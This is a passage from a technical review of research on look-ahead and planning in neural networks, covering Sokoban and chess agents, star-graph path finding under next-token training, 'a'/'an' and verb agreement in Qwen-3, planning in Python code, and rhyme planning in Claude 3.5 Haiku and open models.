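To test this account, the researchers erased the 59 "path" channels' memory between moves, which cut the success rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. They also found the same kinds of weights in four more networks trained from different random starts.

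### Search or learned patterns

Much of the disagreement about these results is over what counts as "search". Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) define it as generating several possible plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that their Sokoban network does not search by that definition. They saw it revise plans but found no sign that it held several at once or represented how good each one was. Bush and colleagues use a looser definition, in which an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on them. They describe the same kind of network as searching from both ends in parallel.

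The 2025 account of the mechanism supports a position between these two. The network develops competing routes and drops those that run into obstacles, which a store of memorized positions would not do. But it seems to choose between conflicting routes by how strongly each is activated, and nobody has found it comparing estimates of their outcomes. This is good evidence of iterative planning but weaker evidence of search in the strict sense.

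The evidence supports the claim that Leela represents a later move and uses it to choose the present one. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares lines, and Cruz's puzzles with two good lines show that both lines matter, but not that the network evaluates them. Leela has only 15 layers and can't take longer over a hard position, so researchers can't test it by giving it extra computing steps.

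Another chess network provides evidence that strong play without search relies partly on familiar positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes a 270-million-parameter transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations. It is rated 2,750 in standard chess but plays closer to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. The rules for moving pieces hardly change, so a network that relied mainly on calculation should lose less strength. Jenner and colleagues consider this network similar to Leela in design and strength, but that doesn't show how Leela itself would do in Chess960.

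### What the training signals imply for models of text

| Network | What it learned from | Can its own choices change its training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Leela's policy network | How often a search visited each move | No, but earlier networks' play produced the data |
| Sokoban networks | Rewards for boxes placed and levels finished | Yes |
| Karvonen's chess language models | The next character in records of human games | No |
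| Base language models | The next token of existing text | No |

Leela's policy learned to look ahead by predicting the results of a search, without being rewarded for its own wins. People also plan what they write, so a model that predicts their text could in principle learn to approximate their planning in the same way. But text provides much less information to learn from. The search results show how visits were divided among all the moves, whereas a text contains only the word the writer chose. A chess position also contains everything needed to work out the best line, and Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles where that line was nearly forced. Half a paragraph usually doesn't contain enough for a reader to work out what the writer meant to say next.

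Leela's look-ahead also differs from pre-caching. Leela treats each position as a separate input and predicts one move, so no later loss can reward it for storing information for later. It represents the rook move to h4 because this helps it choose the knight move now, just as a language model might represent *accountant* to choose "an". The Sokoban networks do carry plans forward, and erasing that memory damages their play, but they learned from rewards that often arrive many moves after the choices that earned them. Next-token training also rewards preparation for later tokens, but only when it improves predictions of text that someone else has already written.

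## Path finding, where next-token training often fails to teach looking ahead

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a puzzle in which looking ahead lowers the next-token loss at exactly one token. Models trained on it learned to predict all the other tokens but guessed at that one.

### A puzzle with one hard step

The puzzle is a graph, a set of numbered points (*nodes*) joined by arrows (*edges*). Several arms lead out from a start node, and the model has to write out the arm that ends at a given goal. Its input is a list of edges in random order, followed by the start and the goal. For example:

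- Edges: 2→8, 7→3, 9→4, 5→2, 7→5, 3→9
- Start: 7
- Goal: 8

From 7, the path can go to 3 or 5, and neither edge shows which one leads to 8. Working backward from 8 is easier. The only edge into 8 comes from 2, the only one into 2 comes from 5, and the only one into 5 comes from 7, so the answer is 7, 5, 2, 8. The numbers and the order of the edges change from puzzle to puzzle, so the model has to learn the procedure. To write the 5, it must already have worked out the rest of the path.

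### Why most of the training signal disappears

Under teacher forcing, the model sees the correct earlier nodes whenever it predicts the next one. In the example, it makes three predictions after the start node:

| Answer so far | Next node | Simplest way to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | Trace the arm back from 8 |
| 7, 5 | 2 | Look up the edge that starts with 5 |
| 7, 5, 2 | 8 | Look up the edge that starts with 2 |

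Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. A model that looks up edges and guesses between 3 and 5 has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, on the first step and almost 0 on the others. A model that solves the puzzle has a loss of 0 on every step. Looking ahead therefore lowers the loss by 0.69 per puzzle, however long the arm is, because each additional node is another lookup.

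The later nodes could have helped teach the procedure, since 2 and 5 are both stages on the way back from 8. But once the model predicts the later nodes by lookup, their losses and gradients are close to zero, and only the first step still trains the network to trace an arm.

To check that the models used the lookup, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a randomly chosen first step. On graphs with up to ten arms, the models followed the chosen arm to its end at least 95.9% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

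### What changing the training did

The researchers trained on 200,000 puzzles and tested on new puzzles of the same shape. The table gives the results for GPT-2 Large, a base model they trained further on the puzzle. The lengths include the start node.

| Training | 2 arms, length 5 | 2 arms, length 20 | 5 arms, length 5 | 10 arms, length 5 | 20 arms, length 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing an arm | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
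| Normal | 48.9% | 49.2% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 3.5% |
| First step only | 50.2% | 50.4% | 18.9% | 10.4% | 4.5% |
| Whole path from the graph alone | 99.9% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 0.0% |
| Path in reverse order | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

A small transformer and a Mamba network (a recurrent design), both trained from scratch, also did no better than guessing after normal training.

Reversing the path makes the task easy because the model writes 8, 2, 5, 7 and can look up each node from the one before. This shows that the network can learn every step of the procedure, but not that it can carry out all the steps internally before writing anything.

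Predicting the whole path from the graph alone does require looking ahead. "Teacherless" training replaced the answer in the model's input with dummy tokens, so the model had no earlier node to look up. Accuracy rose first on the nodes nearest the goal, which suggests that the model learned to work backward. The method failed on the longest and widest graphs, where the model could not fit its training data. Of the networks trained from scratch, only the small transformer succeeded, and only on the smallest graph.

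The model also failed when trained on the first step alone, so the lookup doesn't simply distract it from a step it could otherwise learn. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this step is hard because getting only some of the required operations right doesn't improve the prediction. If finding the step takes three operations and the network has ten candidates for each, only one of the 1,000 combinations predicts better than chance. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) gives a related argument that, after the model has perfected the lookup, learning the right path is at least as hard as learning parity (whether a list of zeros and ones has an odd number of ones).

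The argument from combinations is informal, and Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge an exception. Every backward step in this puzzle is the same operation, so a network that tended to reuse one operation would have only ten candidates to try.

### Easier versions of the same problem

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, found several small changes that let ordinary transformers trained from scratch learn the puzzle. Two of them leave the lookup available. One replaces the goal with a random node from the correct arm, and the other mixes arms of different lengths. In the example, if the goal is 2 instead of 8, the model needs only one backward step to reach 5. A network that has learned this needs just one more step for the original puzzle. Frydenlund concludes that models fail mainly because the original training data contains no easier versions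 of the problem, and that preventing the lookup is not essential.

Frydenlund also questions whether planning is the hard part. In one experiment, the models first had to write down the first and last node of every arm in pairs, which involves no choice between arms. They identified both sets of nodes but usually could not match them, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. The hard part seems to be tracing an arm through a shuffled list of edges. The attention mask adds to the difficulty, because the network needs different procedures depending on whether 5→2 comes before or after 2→8. When each arm's edges appeared in order, with edges from other arms in between, normal training could succeed.

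None of these changes worked well on graphs with many or long arms. Under settings closer to the original experiment, including a fixed set of training puzzles, the random-node method succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs.

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, give further evidence that the mix of training examples matters. They trained small transformers on varied graphs to predict only the next node toward the goal, the kind of single-token training that failed for Bachmann and Nagarajan. The models became nearly perfect at the depths they had trained on when the training graphs were spread evenly between shallow and deep searches, but they did poorly on deep searches when those were rare in training. These models also had no attention mask and trained on 883 million examples, so the mix of depths may not fully explain why they succeeded where Bachmann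 and Nagarajan's failed.

The researchers changed attention weights and inputs one at a time to work out how the trained networks search. The hidden state for each node records which other nodes can be reached from it, and each layer merges these sets. If node 5 reaches 2 and node 2 reaches 8, the merged set for node 5 includes 8. The distance covered can double with every layer, so in principle a few layers are enough for long paths. In practice, training became less likely to succeed as graphs grew, and neither larger networks nor writing out the search step by step solved the problem.

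*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that each additional layer can double how far ahead a transformer checks before a move. It proves that training finds a solution only for a two-layer mechanism on a specially designed set of examples. A transformer may therefore be able to represent a long look-ahead that it doesn't learn in training.

### Predicting several tokens at once

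In *multi-token prediction*, the network has extra output layers that predict the second, third and later tokens ahead from the same hidden state. Training averages the losses of all the outputs, but the model still generates text with the ordinary next-token output. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on star graphs with two arms of five nodes. With next-token training, accuracy stayed at 50% regardless of the amount of data. Training the model to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples.

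A single extra token can help because it is closer to the goal. At node 7 in the example, the ordinary output has to predict 5, two steps back from 8, while the extra output has to predict 2, one step back. The extra loss therefore gives the model an easier version of the problem at the position where it has to choose. Consistent with this, Huang and colleagues found that when they trained a two-layer network on arms of three nodes with multi-token training, the first layer attended to the goal and the second to the node that points to it. Next-token training did not produce this pattern.

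They also tested a binary tree, in which every node on the path branches, so the model can't find the next node by lookup. Here next-token training did begin to work, and its accuracy improved with more data and larger networks. Multi-token training was still better in most settings, especially with little data or a small network. It also helped on two other kinds of puzzle:

| Training | Reaching a target number by arithmetic | Satisfying a set of logical conditions |
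|---|---|---|
| Next token | 60.3% | 10.4% |
| Next 2 tokens | 60.4% | 28.2% |
| Next 7 tokens | 64.9% | 87.5% |

The gain on the arithmetic puzzle is small, so the method's value depends heavily on the task. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that training on several future tokens made next-token predictions significantly worse. It proposes predicting future hidden states instead, and a model trained this way solved star graphs almost perfectly. In *Thinking into the Future* (2026), Noci, Bachmann and colleagues feed hidden states back into the network for several steps before it outputs a token, and train each step to match a later token. Their method beat ordinary training on mazes and Sudoku.

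### Measuring how far ahead a network prepares

Accuracy on a puzzle doesn't show how far ahead a network's computation reaches. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues measured this without training a probe to predict later words. They trained one network to compress a large block of hidden states into a single code from a fixed list, and another to reconstruct the states from that code. One code summarized the hidden states over the whole prompt, and another summarized the final-layer state at each later token. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and computed the *mutual information*:

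I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · ln [p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))]

This is zero when one code gives no information about the other. If each code takes two values equally often and the two codes always match, it is ln 2, or about 0.69. The researchers divided each result by the largest one in the same experiment, so the values show how information changes with distance but cannot be compared between tasks.

The researchers trained transformers from scratch with the architecture of the smallest GPT-3 model. On sentences generated by an artificial grammar, the mutual information between the prompt's code and a later token's code fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. On path finding, it stayed comparatively high across the path. For paths of four nodes, the prompt's code held more information about the third node than about the second, which would be consistent with the network working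 backward from the goal.

Each graph contained two correct paths and a decoy, so the researchers could test whether the network also represents the correct path it doesn't take. For puzzles the model solved, they divided the information about the unused correct path by the information about the decoy.

| Path length | Training | Ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nodes | Next token | 7.60 | 92% |
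| 4 nodes | Multi-token | 6.29 | 88% |
| 6 nodes | Next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| 6 nodes | Multi-token | 1.82 | 85% |

All the ratios are above 1, so the prompt's code shares more information with the unused correct path than with the decoy. This does not necessarily mean that the network considers both paths and chooses between them. A code that recorded only which nodes lie next to the goal would also share more information with a correct path than with a decoy that never reaches the goal. The researchers do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

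Next-token training did well here on short paths, where only two nodes lie between start and goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan had predicted that short paths would be learnable because they involve few combinations of operations to try. The 60% on longer paths is less impressive. If all three paths leave the start node, a model that picked one at random and followed it without error would be right two-thirds of the time.

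### Graphs stored in the weights

The same star-shaped graph becomes learnable when the model memorizes it instead of reading it in the prompt. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch on the edges of one fixed graph with up to 50,000 nodes, and on complete paths to the ends of some arms. On arms whose full paths they had never seen, the models chose the first step with up to 100% accuracy, even when trained only on the edges and the first steps of the other paths.

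By the argument about combinations, this should be very hard because the arms were up to ten steps long. The researchers' explanation is that the network gives nodes on the same arm similar internal vectors as it memorizes the edges, so it can find the first step by picking the neighbor of the start whose vector is most similar to the goal's, without chaining the steps together. This arrangement emerged even when the researchers trained on only single edges, and they do not fully know why. On large graphs, the models needed training on each edge in both directions.

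This is a limited kind of look-ahead. The network takes the later destination into account but may never represent the nodes in between. This look-ahead also depends on the graph staying the same throughout training, whereas the original puzzle presents a new graph each time.

### From puzzles to ordinary text

All these experiments required the model to look ahead, but that was not enough for it to learn to do so. Next-token training worked when looking ahead lowered the loss and the network could learn to do it in manageable stages, such as shorter paths, nearer goals or a stored map of the graph. In the original puzzle, predicting the first step correctly would have lowered the loss by 0.69, but the training provided no such stages.

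Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories pose a similar problem. If a novel reveals in its last chapter that a traitor was a double agent, a model can predict the ending from earlier clues, so it may never learn to plan an ending and plant clues for it. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test this and say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text generation. Frydenlund thinks the failure is unlikely to be as severe in complex tasks, because such small changes make the puzzle learnable. Ordinary text also contains dependencies of many lengths, including some that reach only one word ahead, so it probably offers more of the easy cases that the original puzzle lacks.

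## Choosing "a" or "an" for a noun not yet written

The choice between "a" and "an" is a small, clear test of planning in a language model. It has only two answers, so it is easy to score, and the noun that decides it is often easy to guess, unlike the correct arm of a star graph.

The idea goes back at least to forum debates about GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020. One commenter reported that GPT-3's choice of article depended on whether a description fit a tiger or an orangutan, and argued that the model must have inferred the animal first. The commenter conceded that the two descriptions used different words, and that a phrase like "clever great ape" might make "an" more likely through simple word statistics. The exchange took place under a post on myopia by Murphy and others. They replied that a model is myopic if it minimizes the loss on the next token alone. By that definition,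 inferring *orangutan* to predict "an" is still myopic, because the inference helps predict the next token. The debate drew only on GPT-3's outputs, which can't show whether the model represented an animal at all.

### Qwen-3 on 458 descriptions

Hanna and Ameisen ran the test on instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and examined the internals of the five sizes up to 14 billion. They wrote 458 prompts that describe a profession or an object and stop just before the article, as in the sentence about financial records. Each prompt began with one solved example, because the models didn't follow the format without one.

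The right article was "a" in 353 prompts and "an" in 105, so a model that always chose "a" would be right 77% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen therefore report recall for each article separately, meaning the share of prompts requiring that article on which it was the model's top choice. Recall of "a" was above 0.8 at every model size. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters never chose "an", those with 4 and 8 billion sometimes did, and recall of "an" passed 0.8 only at 14 billion.

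The smaller models could usually predict the noun. When the researchers supplied the correct article, models of every size produced the intended noun in more than 60% of cases, and the larger ones did so in more than 80%. Supplying the article makes the noun easier to predict, since "an" rules out *bookkeeper*, but the smaller models' trouble was mainly in choosing an article to match the noun.

### What the *accountant* features do

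In the 14-billion-parameter model, transcoder features for *accountant* are active at the word "is", before the model has written the article or the noun. They activate other features that raise the score of "an". The *accountant* features seem to represent the word wherever it is relevant, and are not specific to planning.

To test these features in bulk, Hanna and Ameisen counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at the last token of the prompt and either raised the score of the intended noun (or its first piece) or had that noun in at least five of the ten texts that activate it most. Setting these features to zero on prompts the model had got right lowered the probability of "an". Multiplying them by five on prompts the model had got wrong sharply raised it. Removing the same number of random features sometimes did harm too, but boosting random features did not help.

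Neither intervention had much effect on prompts where the answer was "a". The models seem to strongly favor "a", the more common article, by default and to need the noun only to choose "an". So the evidence for planning is limited to the 105 prompts that call for "an", and a correct "a" is little evidence either way about whether the model looked ahead.

Boosting also worked on the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so they have the connection from noun to article but do not use it reliably. To find out why, Hanna and Ameisen counted the active planning features. The two smallest models had few on any "an" prompt. The middle two had many when they answered correctly and far fewer when they failed, while the 14-billion-parameter model had many in both cases. The middle models therefore fail at least partly because they do not activate the noun strongly enough in time.

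### Verbs, Spanish articles and Chinese measure words

The same design works wherever an early word must agree with a later one. In "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the verb depends on a number the model still has to compute. In Spanish, the article depends on the gender of the noun that follows, such as *pulpo* (octopus).

| Task | Prompts | Recall of the rarer form | Effect of changing planning features |
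|---|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | 458 | "an": zero up to 1.7B, above 0.8 at 14B | Strong for "an", almost none for "a" |
| "is" or "are" | 360 | "is": poor below 8B, perfect from 8B | Strong for "is", none for "are" |
| *el* or *la* | 411 | *la*: rises with size, never above 0.6 | Little |

The verb task shows most clearly that models can work out an answer without choosing the word that agrees with it. After the correct verb, models of every size gave the correct number. The small models did so even after the wrong verb, producing sentences like "there are 1 dog". The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models did much worse after a wrong verb, and tended to write 1 after "is" whatever the result of the subtraction. Because these larger models also fit the number to the verb, a wrong verb in generated text could lead them to give a wrong number where a smaller model would have given the right one.

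Results were worst in Spanish, where the models had far fewer planning features. The features they did have often responded to the English noun, which has no grammatical gender. A feature for "octopus" cannot determine the article unless the network also retrieves *pulpo* and its gender. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that Spanish results were worse because Qwen-3 is weaker in Spanish than in English and Chinese.

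They also tested Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun, a little like "head" in "four head of cattle". In ten sentences, they suppressed the planning features for one noun and boosted those for another, to see whether the measure word would change to match the new noun. It did in 20% of cases in the smallest model and 52% in the largest. Ten sentences is a small sample, and interventions that allowed only direct effects still worked about half as often, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns.

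### Two simpler explanations

The model might instead store "an accountant" as a single long word, so that writing "an" only begins that word and involves no planning. Hanna and Ameisen answer with the verb task, since a model is much less likely to store "is 1 dog" as a unit. Their experiment with wrong articles also counts against this explanation. When forced to continue after the wrong article, the best models still wrote the intended noun in 30% to 40% of cases, which should not happen so often if the noun were stored only as part of "an accountant".

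Another possibility is that the *accountant* feature raises the probability of "an" by accident. The direction it adds to the hidden state might happen to lie close to the one that the output step converts into "an", and a general mechanism for predicting articles would supply the rest of the effect. To test this, the researchers changed the planning features while holding all other features fixed, which left only the direct path to the output. The effects were much weaker, and boosting the planning features lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it. Most of the influence therefore passes through intermediate features, including those that promote "a" or "an".

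The direct effects were also weak in the verb task, but somewhat larger than in the article task. The article task is therefore stronger evidence against the idea of an accidental overlap, though the verb task is stronger evidence against the idea of a stored unit.

In a further experiment, meant to support the case against overlap, the researchers boosted planning features from the article task while the models continued children's stories. The models often wrote the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it. The features evidently do not promote the article by themselves. They seem to need a sentence that already calls for an article, so the experiments found a way of choosing between "a" and "an", not a general ability to build a phrase around a noun.

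### Base models

All the experiments on features used instruction-tuned models, so they can't show that next-token training produced the mechanism. Hanna and Ameisen therefore also ran the base versions, up to 14 billion parameters, on the article and verb tasks. The base models were slightly better at articles, with higher recall of "an" at 1.7 billion parameters and above. The tuned models were much better at verbs, and only they reached high recall of "is". Like the tuned models, the base models could do the subtraction and gave the right number even after the wrong verb.

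Hanna and Ameisen attribute the split to the data, since the article prompts resemble ordinary text, while the verb prompts involve arithmetic, which instruction tuning emphasizes. Choosing the right article, at least, did not require tuning, but these tests measured only behavior. A base model that chooses "an" correctly might not use the same circuit as its tuned version. Evidence on the internals of base models comes from other work.

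### Steering the answer to a question

Maar et al. tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, in both base and instruction-tuned versions. They used questions whose answers are common nouns and paired a noun that takes "an" with one that takes "a", such as *elephant* and *whale*. They steered each of the ten pairs in both directions, for a total of 20 steering directions.

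For each noun they had 13 questions that strongly suggest it, and computed the steering vector from the average hidden states on these:

v = 1.5 × (average for *whale* questions − average for *elephant* questions)

They then added v at one layer and one token near the end of a new question about an elephant, before the model had written any of its answer. The token was the question mark, the word before it or the line break after it, whichever worked best for that model. It was usually the word before the question mark.

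Steering made the target noun more frequent in the answers, though still much rarer than in answers to questions about that noun. In all 23 models, it also shifted the article toward the form that fits the target noun. For example, steering toward *whale* produced more "a" and less "an". On neutral questions that either noun could answer, the effect appeared in both base and tuned models but was stronger in tuned ones. Because this result comes from an intervention, it is better evidence that base models adjust the article to a coming noun than the Qwen-3 recall scores are.

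The design has a weakness, however, because every pair contrasts an "an" noun with an "a" noun. The difference between the averages therefore contains whatever distinguishes the two sets of questions, which may include a direct signal for the article. Steering could then change the article without going through the noun, and the noun might change partly because the article had changed. Steering between *elephant* and *owl*, which both take "an", would help to separate these effects.

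A smaller experiment on Gemma3 27B bears on the problem. The model answered subtraction questions, ten with the answer 1 and ten with the answer 3, and had to write "is" or "are" before the number. When the answer was 3, steering toward 1 changed the verb to "is" in 9.4% of cases and the number to 1 in 9.0%. When Maar et al. wrote "is" into the prompt without steering, the model never wrote 1. The steering therefore changed the number by some means other than changing the verb, which suggests that it acted on a representation of the answer.

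That evidence is weak, though. On one question, about lost keys, steering produced "is" in 93% of cases, which would account for almost all of the 9.4% average over ten questions. In the other direction, steering toward 3 changed the verb to "are" in 52.8% of cases and never changed the number. Steering a plan for the number that also set the verb should have changed both, so in this direction the vector seems to have carried information only about the verb. The same could be true of "a" and "an".

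### Planning in code

Agreement between neighboring words is a very short form of planning. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, looked for longer ones in short Python programs, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2 2B. They call a feature a planning feature if it passes two tests:

- Its direction, converted into token scores, ranks a particular later token near the top.
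- Subtracting it at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output.

A feature that affects the later token only just before the model generates it counts as improvisation. The analysis excludes cases where the later token already appears in the prompt or where steering makes the output nonsensical.

In one task, the program must find the largest number that can be formed from a list of digits. The tuned model begins its first line with "digits" and then calls "sort" on the list. A feature in layer 17 promotes "sort" before the model writes "digits". When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model began with "max_num" instead, never sorted anything, and failed the tests. The model's first word depended on the later word "sort", much as the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun that follows.

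Another of their cases is harder to accept. The task is to compute a tetrahedral number using the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6, and they trace the plan for the "2" to a first-layer feature at the word "find". But the prompts open with the same general instruction to write a function, and "find" comes before the model has read which number to compute. A hidden state cannot depend on later text, so this feature can't hold a plan for that formula. Suppressing it did make the program use a faulty recursive rule, but an intervention can pass both tests simply by disturbing something the later computation needs.

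Of 60 tasks that the tuned model solved, the method labeled 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and did not clearly classify the rest. The base model solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It also had planning features, but sometimes for the wrong token. On the tetrahedral number task, it had features for both "2" and a minus sign, and wrote a wrong formula. When the minus sign features were suppressed, it wrote the right one. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning that the base model already has. The sample is small, and the planned tasks may have been harder. The researchers chose tasks that the tuned model could solve, so its perfect score is no evidence that it plans better. They also found no planning in the same tuned model when it completed a couplet.

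### Why the onset differs between studies

Maar et al. find planning in models starting at 1 billion parameters, while Hanna and Ameisen find that Qwen-3 chooses articles reliably only from 14 billion. Much of the difference comes from their criteria. Hanna and Ameisen require "an" to be the model's top choice without intervention. Maar et al. require only that steering change how often the model produces "an", which can happen in a model that usually picks the wrong article. Boosting the planning features is closer to Maar et al.'s test, and the Qwen-3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also respond to it, so the remaining disagreement is about smaller models.

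The materials differ too. Maar et al. kept only questions that at least two of three fairly small models had answered correctly, and their nouns are words like *eye* and *river*. Their prompts began with two solved examples, one with "a" and one with "an", while the Qwen-3 prompts had a single example, usually with "a". Maar et al. also reported results from the layer and position where steering worked best in each model. These choices all make an effect easier to find in small models. Model family may also matter, since the 1-billion-parameter models were not Qwen models.

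The model size at which planning first appears can depend on the measure used, even within a single study. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) decoded information about the coming rhyme from Gemma-3 models of every size from 1 billion parameters up. But when they patched the hidden states, they found that only the 27-billion-parameter model relied on that information.

Articles are very common, so it is odd that a model with 8 billion parameters still often gets them wrong. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn, because each kind of agreement needs its own connection from the later word to the earlier one, and that models learn it only after they have exhausted simpler ways of lowering the loss. Always favoring "a" is one of those simpler ways, and it adds little to the loss in most text.

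Teacher forcing may also weaken the pressure to plan, as they note, but for articles this can be only part of the explanation. A model that ignores the upcoming noun has a higher loss at the article itself, whatever text follows. The hypothesis should therefore matter more for plans whose benefit comes many tokens later, such as the clues in a story.

The comparisons between base and tuned models do not isolate the effect of teacher forcing, because tuning changes the training data as well as the method. If learning from their own output led models to plan, tuned models might choose articles better, but the tuned Qwen-3 models did slightly worse. The tuned models that Maar et al. steered, however, responded more strongly on neutral questions.

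## Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Choosing between "a" and "an" takes only a short look ahead because an article stands next to its noun. A rhyming couplet can require a longer one. Its second line has to make sense and end on a word that rhymes with the first line, and that word is still several tokens away when the line begins. A model could write freely and look for a rhyming word only near the end of the line, which researchers call improvisation, or it could choose the last word first and write a line that leads up to it. Either method can produce a good couplet, so the finished text doesn't show which one the model used.

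### A rabbit at the line break

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an instruction-tuned chatbot model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. Maar et al. point out that outside researchers can't reproduce the results because Anthropic doesn't release the model's weights.

The prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and gave the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model, always choosing its most probable token, continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise the last word of the line, with some features promoting words that rhyme and others promoting words that make sense. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, they had set out to show that the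 model did not plan ahead.

They used a transcoder with 30 million features and traced the word "rabbit" back through the network. The graph had three main stages:

1. Features active at "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for rhymes with the sounds "eet", "it" and "et".
2. These activate features for particular words that could end the next line, including "rabbit" and "habit". They are active at the line break, before the model has written any of the second line.
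3. At the last token before the end of the second line, the word features feed other features that raise the score of "rabbit".

The researchers then traced the word "like" in the middle of the line and found that the "rabbit" features at the line break also contributed to it. These features promoted a group of features that are active before phrases such as "like a", which suit a line ending in a comparison with an animal. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model replaced this wording with a transition that suits "habit". Maar et al. give the example "His hunger was a powerful habit".

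Both versions begin "His hunger was", so the choice between "rabbit" and "habit" didn't change the first three words. This hints at pre-caching, because the model had represented the rhyme word when it made little visible difference to the next token. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, since the probabilities of those three words may have changed.

### Suppressing and injecting the last word

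Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph by intervening on the model. Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made "habit" a likely ending. They also injected a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem, and the model wrote a line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The "green" feature responds to the word in many contexts, including misspellings. Like the *accountant* features in Qwen-3, it represents a word in general and isn't used only for planning.

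The researchers tried the same intervention at different tokens, suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and boosting the "green" feature. It changed the final word only when applied at the line break. If the features had simply made the model more likely to write "green" at any time, steering in the middle of the second line should have worked as well.

To test how general this was, they injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. In 70% of cases, the model ended its line with the injected word. After a first line about moonlight, the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". In both new lines, the earlier words lead naturally to the ending.

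Other successes are less convincing. One poem begins with a bot named Claude, and the "green" version continues "who tried to be helpful and green", where nothing earlier in the line leads to "green". The 70% therefore measures how often the line ended with the injected word, not how well the rest of the line suited it. One of the listed successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal more than the exact word, and the count may include near matches.

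Injecting "green" shows that the rest of the network can write toward a word represented at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit", a word the model had represented by itself, is better evidence that the model relies on such a representation when researchers don't intervene, though this evidence comes from a few worked examples.

Lindsey and colleagues present these examples as proof that the mechanism exists, not that it is typical. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed the features in the other half, or the model may not always plan. Across all the prompts they tried, they got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter, and they acknowledge that the published cases are a biased sample.

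### Steering 23 open models

Maar et al. looked for a test that needed fewer resources and that other researchers could repeat on open models. They chose ten rhyme families, or sets of words that rhyme, such as *king* and *ring*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each family, or 1,050 in all. The researchers used 85 lines per family to compute steering vectors and kept 20 for testing.

They used the same 23 models, base and tuned, and the same steering method as in their question experiment, but each vector now represented the change from one rhyme family to another. They added the vector at only one token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. For each test line they sampled 50 continuations, giving 1,000 couplets for each rhyme family or steering direction.

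Steering worked on nearly all of the models. A steered model usually produced the new rhyme about as often as it produced the natural one without steering. Steering was much less effective on the two weakest rhymers, the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B. Larger models rhymed more consistently than smaller ones, and tuned models more than their base versions.

Steering the rhyme also changed the words before it. Given a first line that ended in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two lines differ from the third word on.

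To measure this across all the couplets, Maar et al. counted the positions in the second line where steering changed the model's most probable next token, and the positions where it strongly changed the whole probability distribution. Both counts were generally higher in larger and tuned models. The position of the first change varied much less with model size.

A changed word in the middle of the line could still be a side effect that doesn't make the new rhyme easier to reach, so Maar et al. needed to test whether the new wording leads to the new ending.

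### Regenerating the last word without the first line

For that test, they deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the same model complete what remained. One such line begins "And stood for years, enduring every" and originally ended with "trick", to rhyme with "brick". With the first line gone, the model has no rhyme to match. If it still ends the line with a word like "trick" unusually often, the earlier words must favor that ending.

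In all 23 models, the original rhyme family appeared in such completions more often than the other nine families did by chance. With lines written under steering, the target family came up about as often as the natural family did with unsteered lines. Larger and tuned models generally scored higher.

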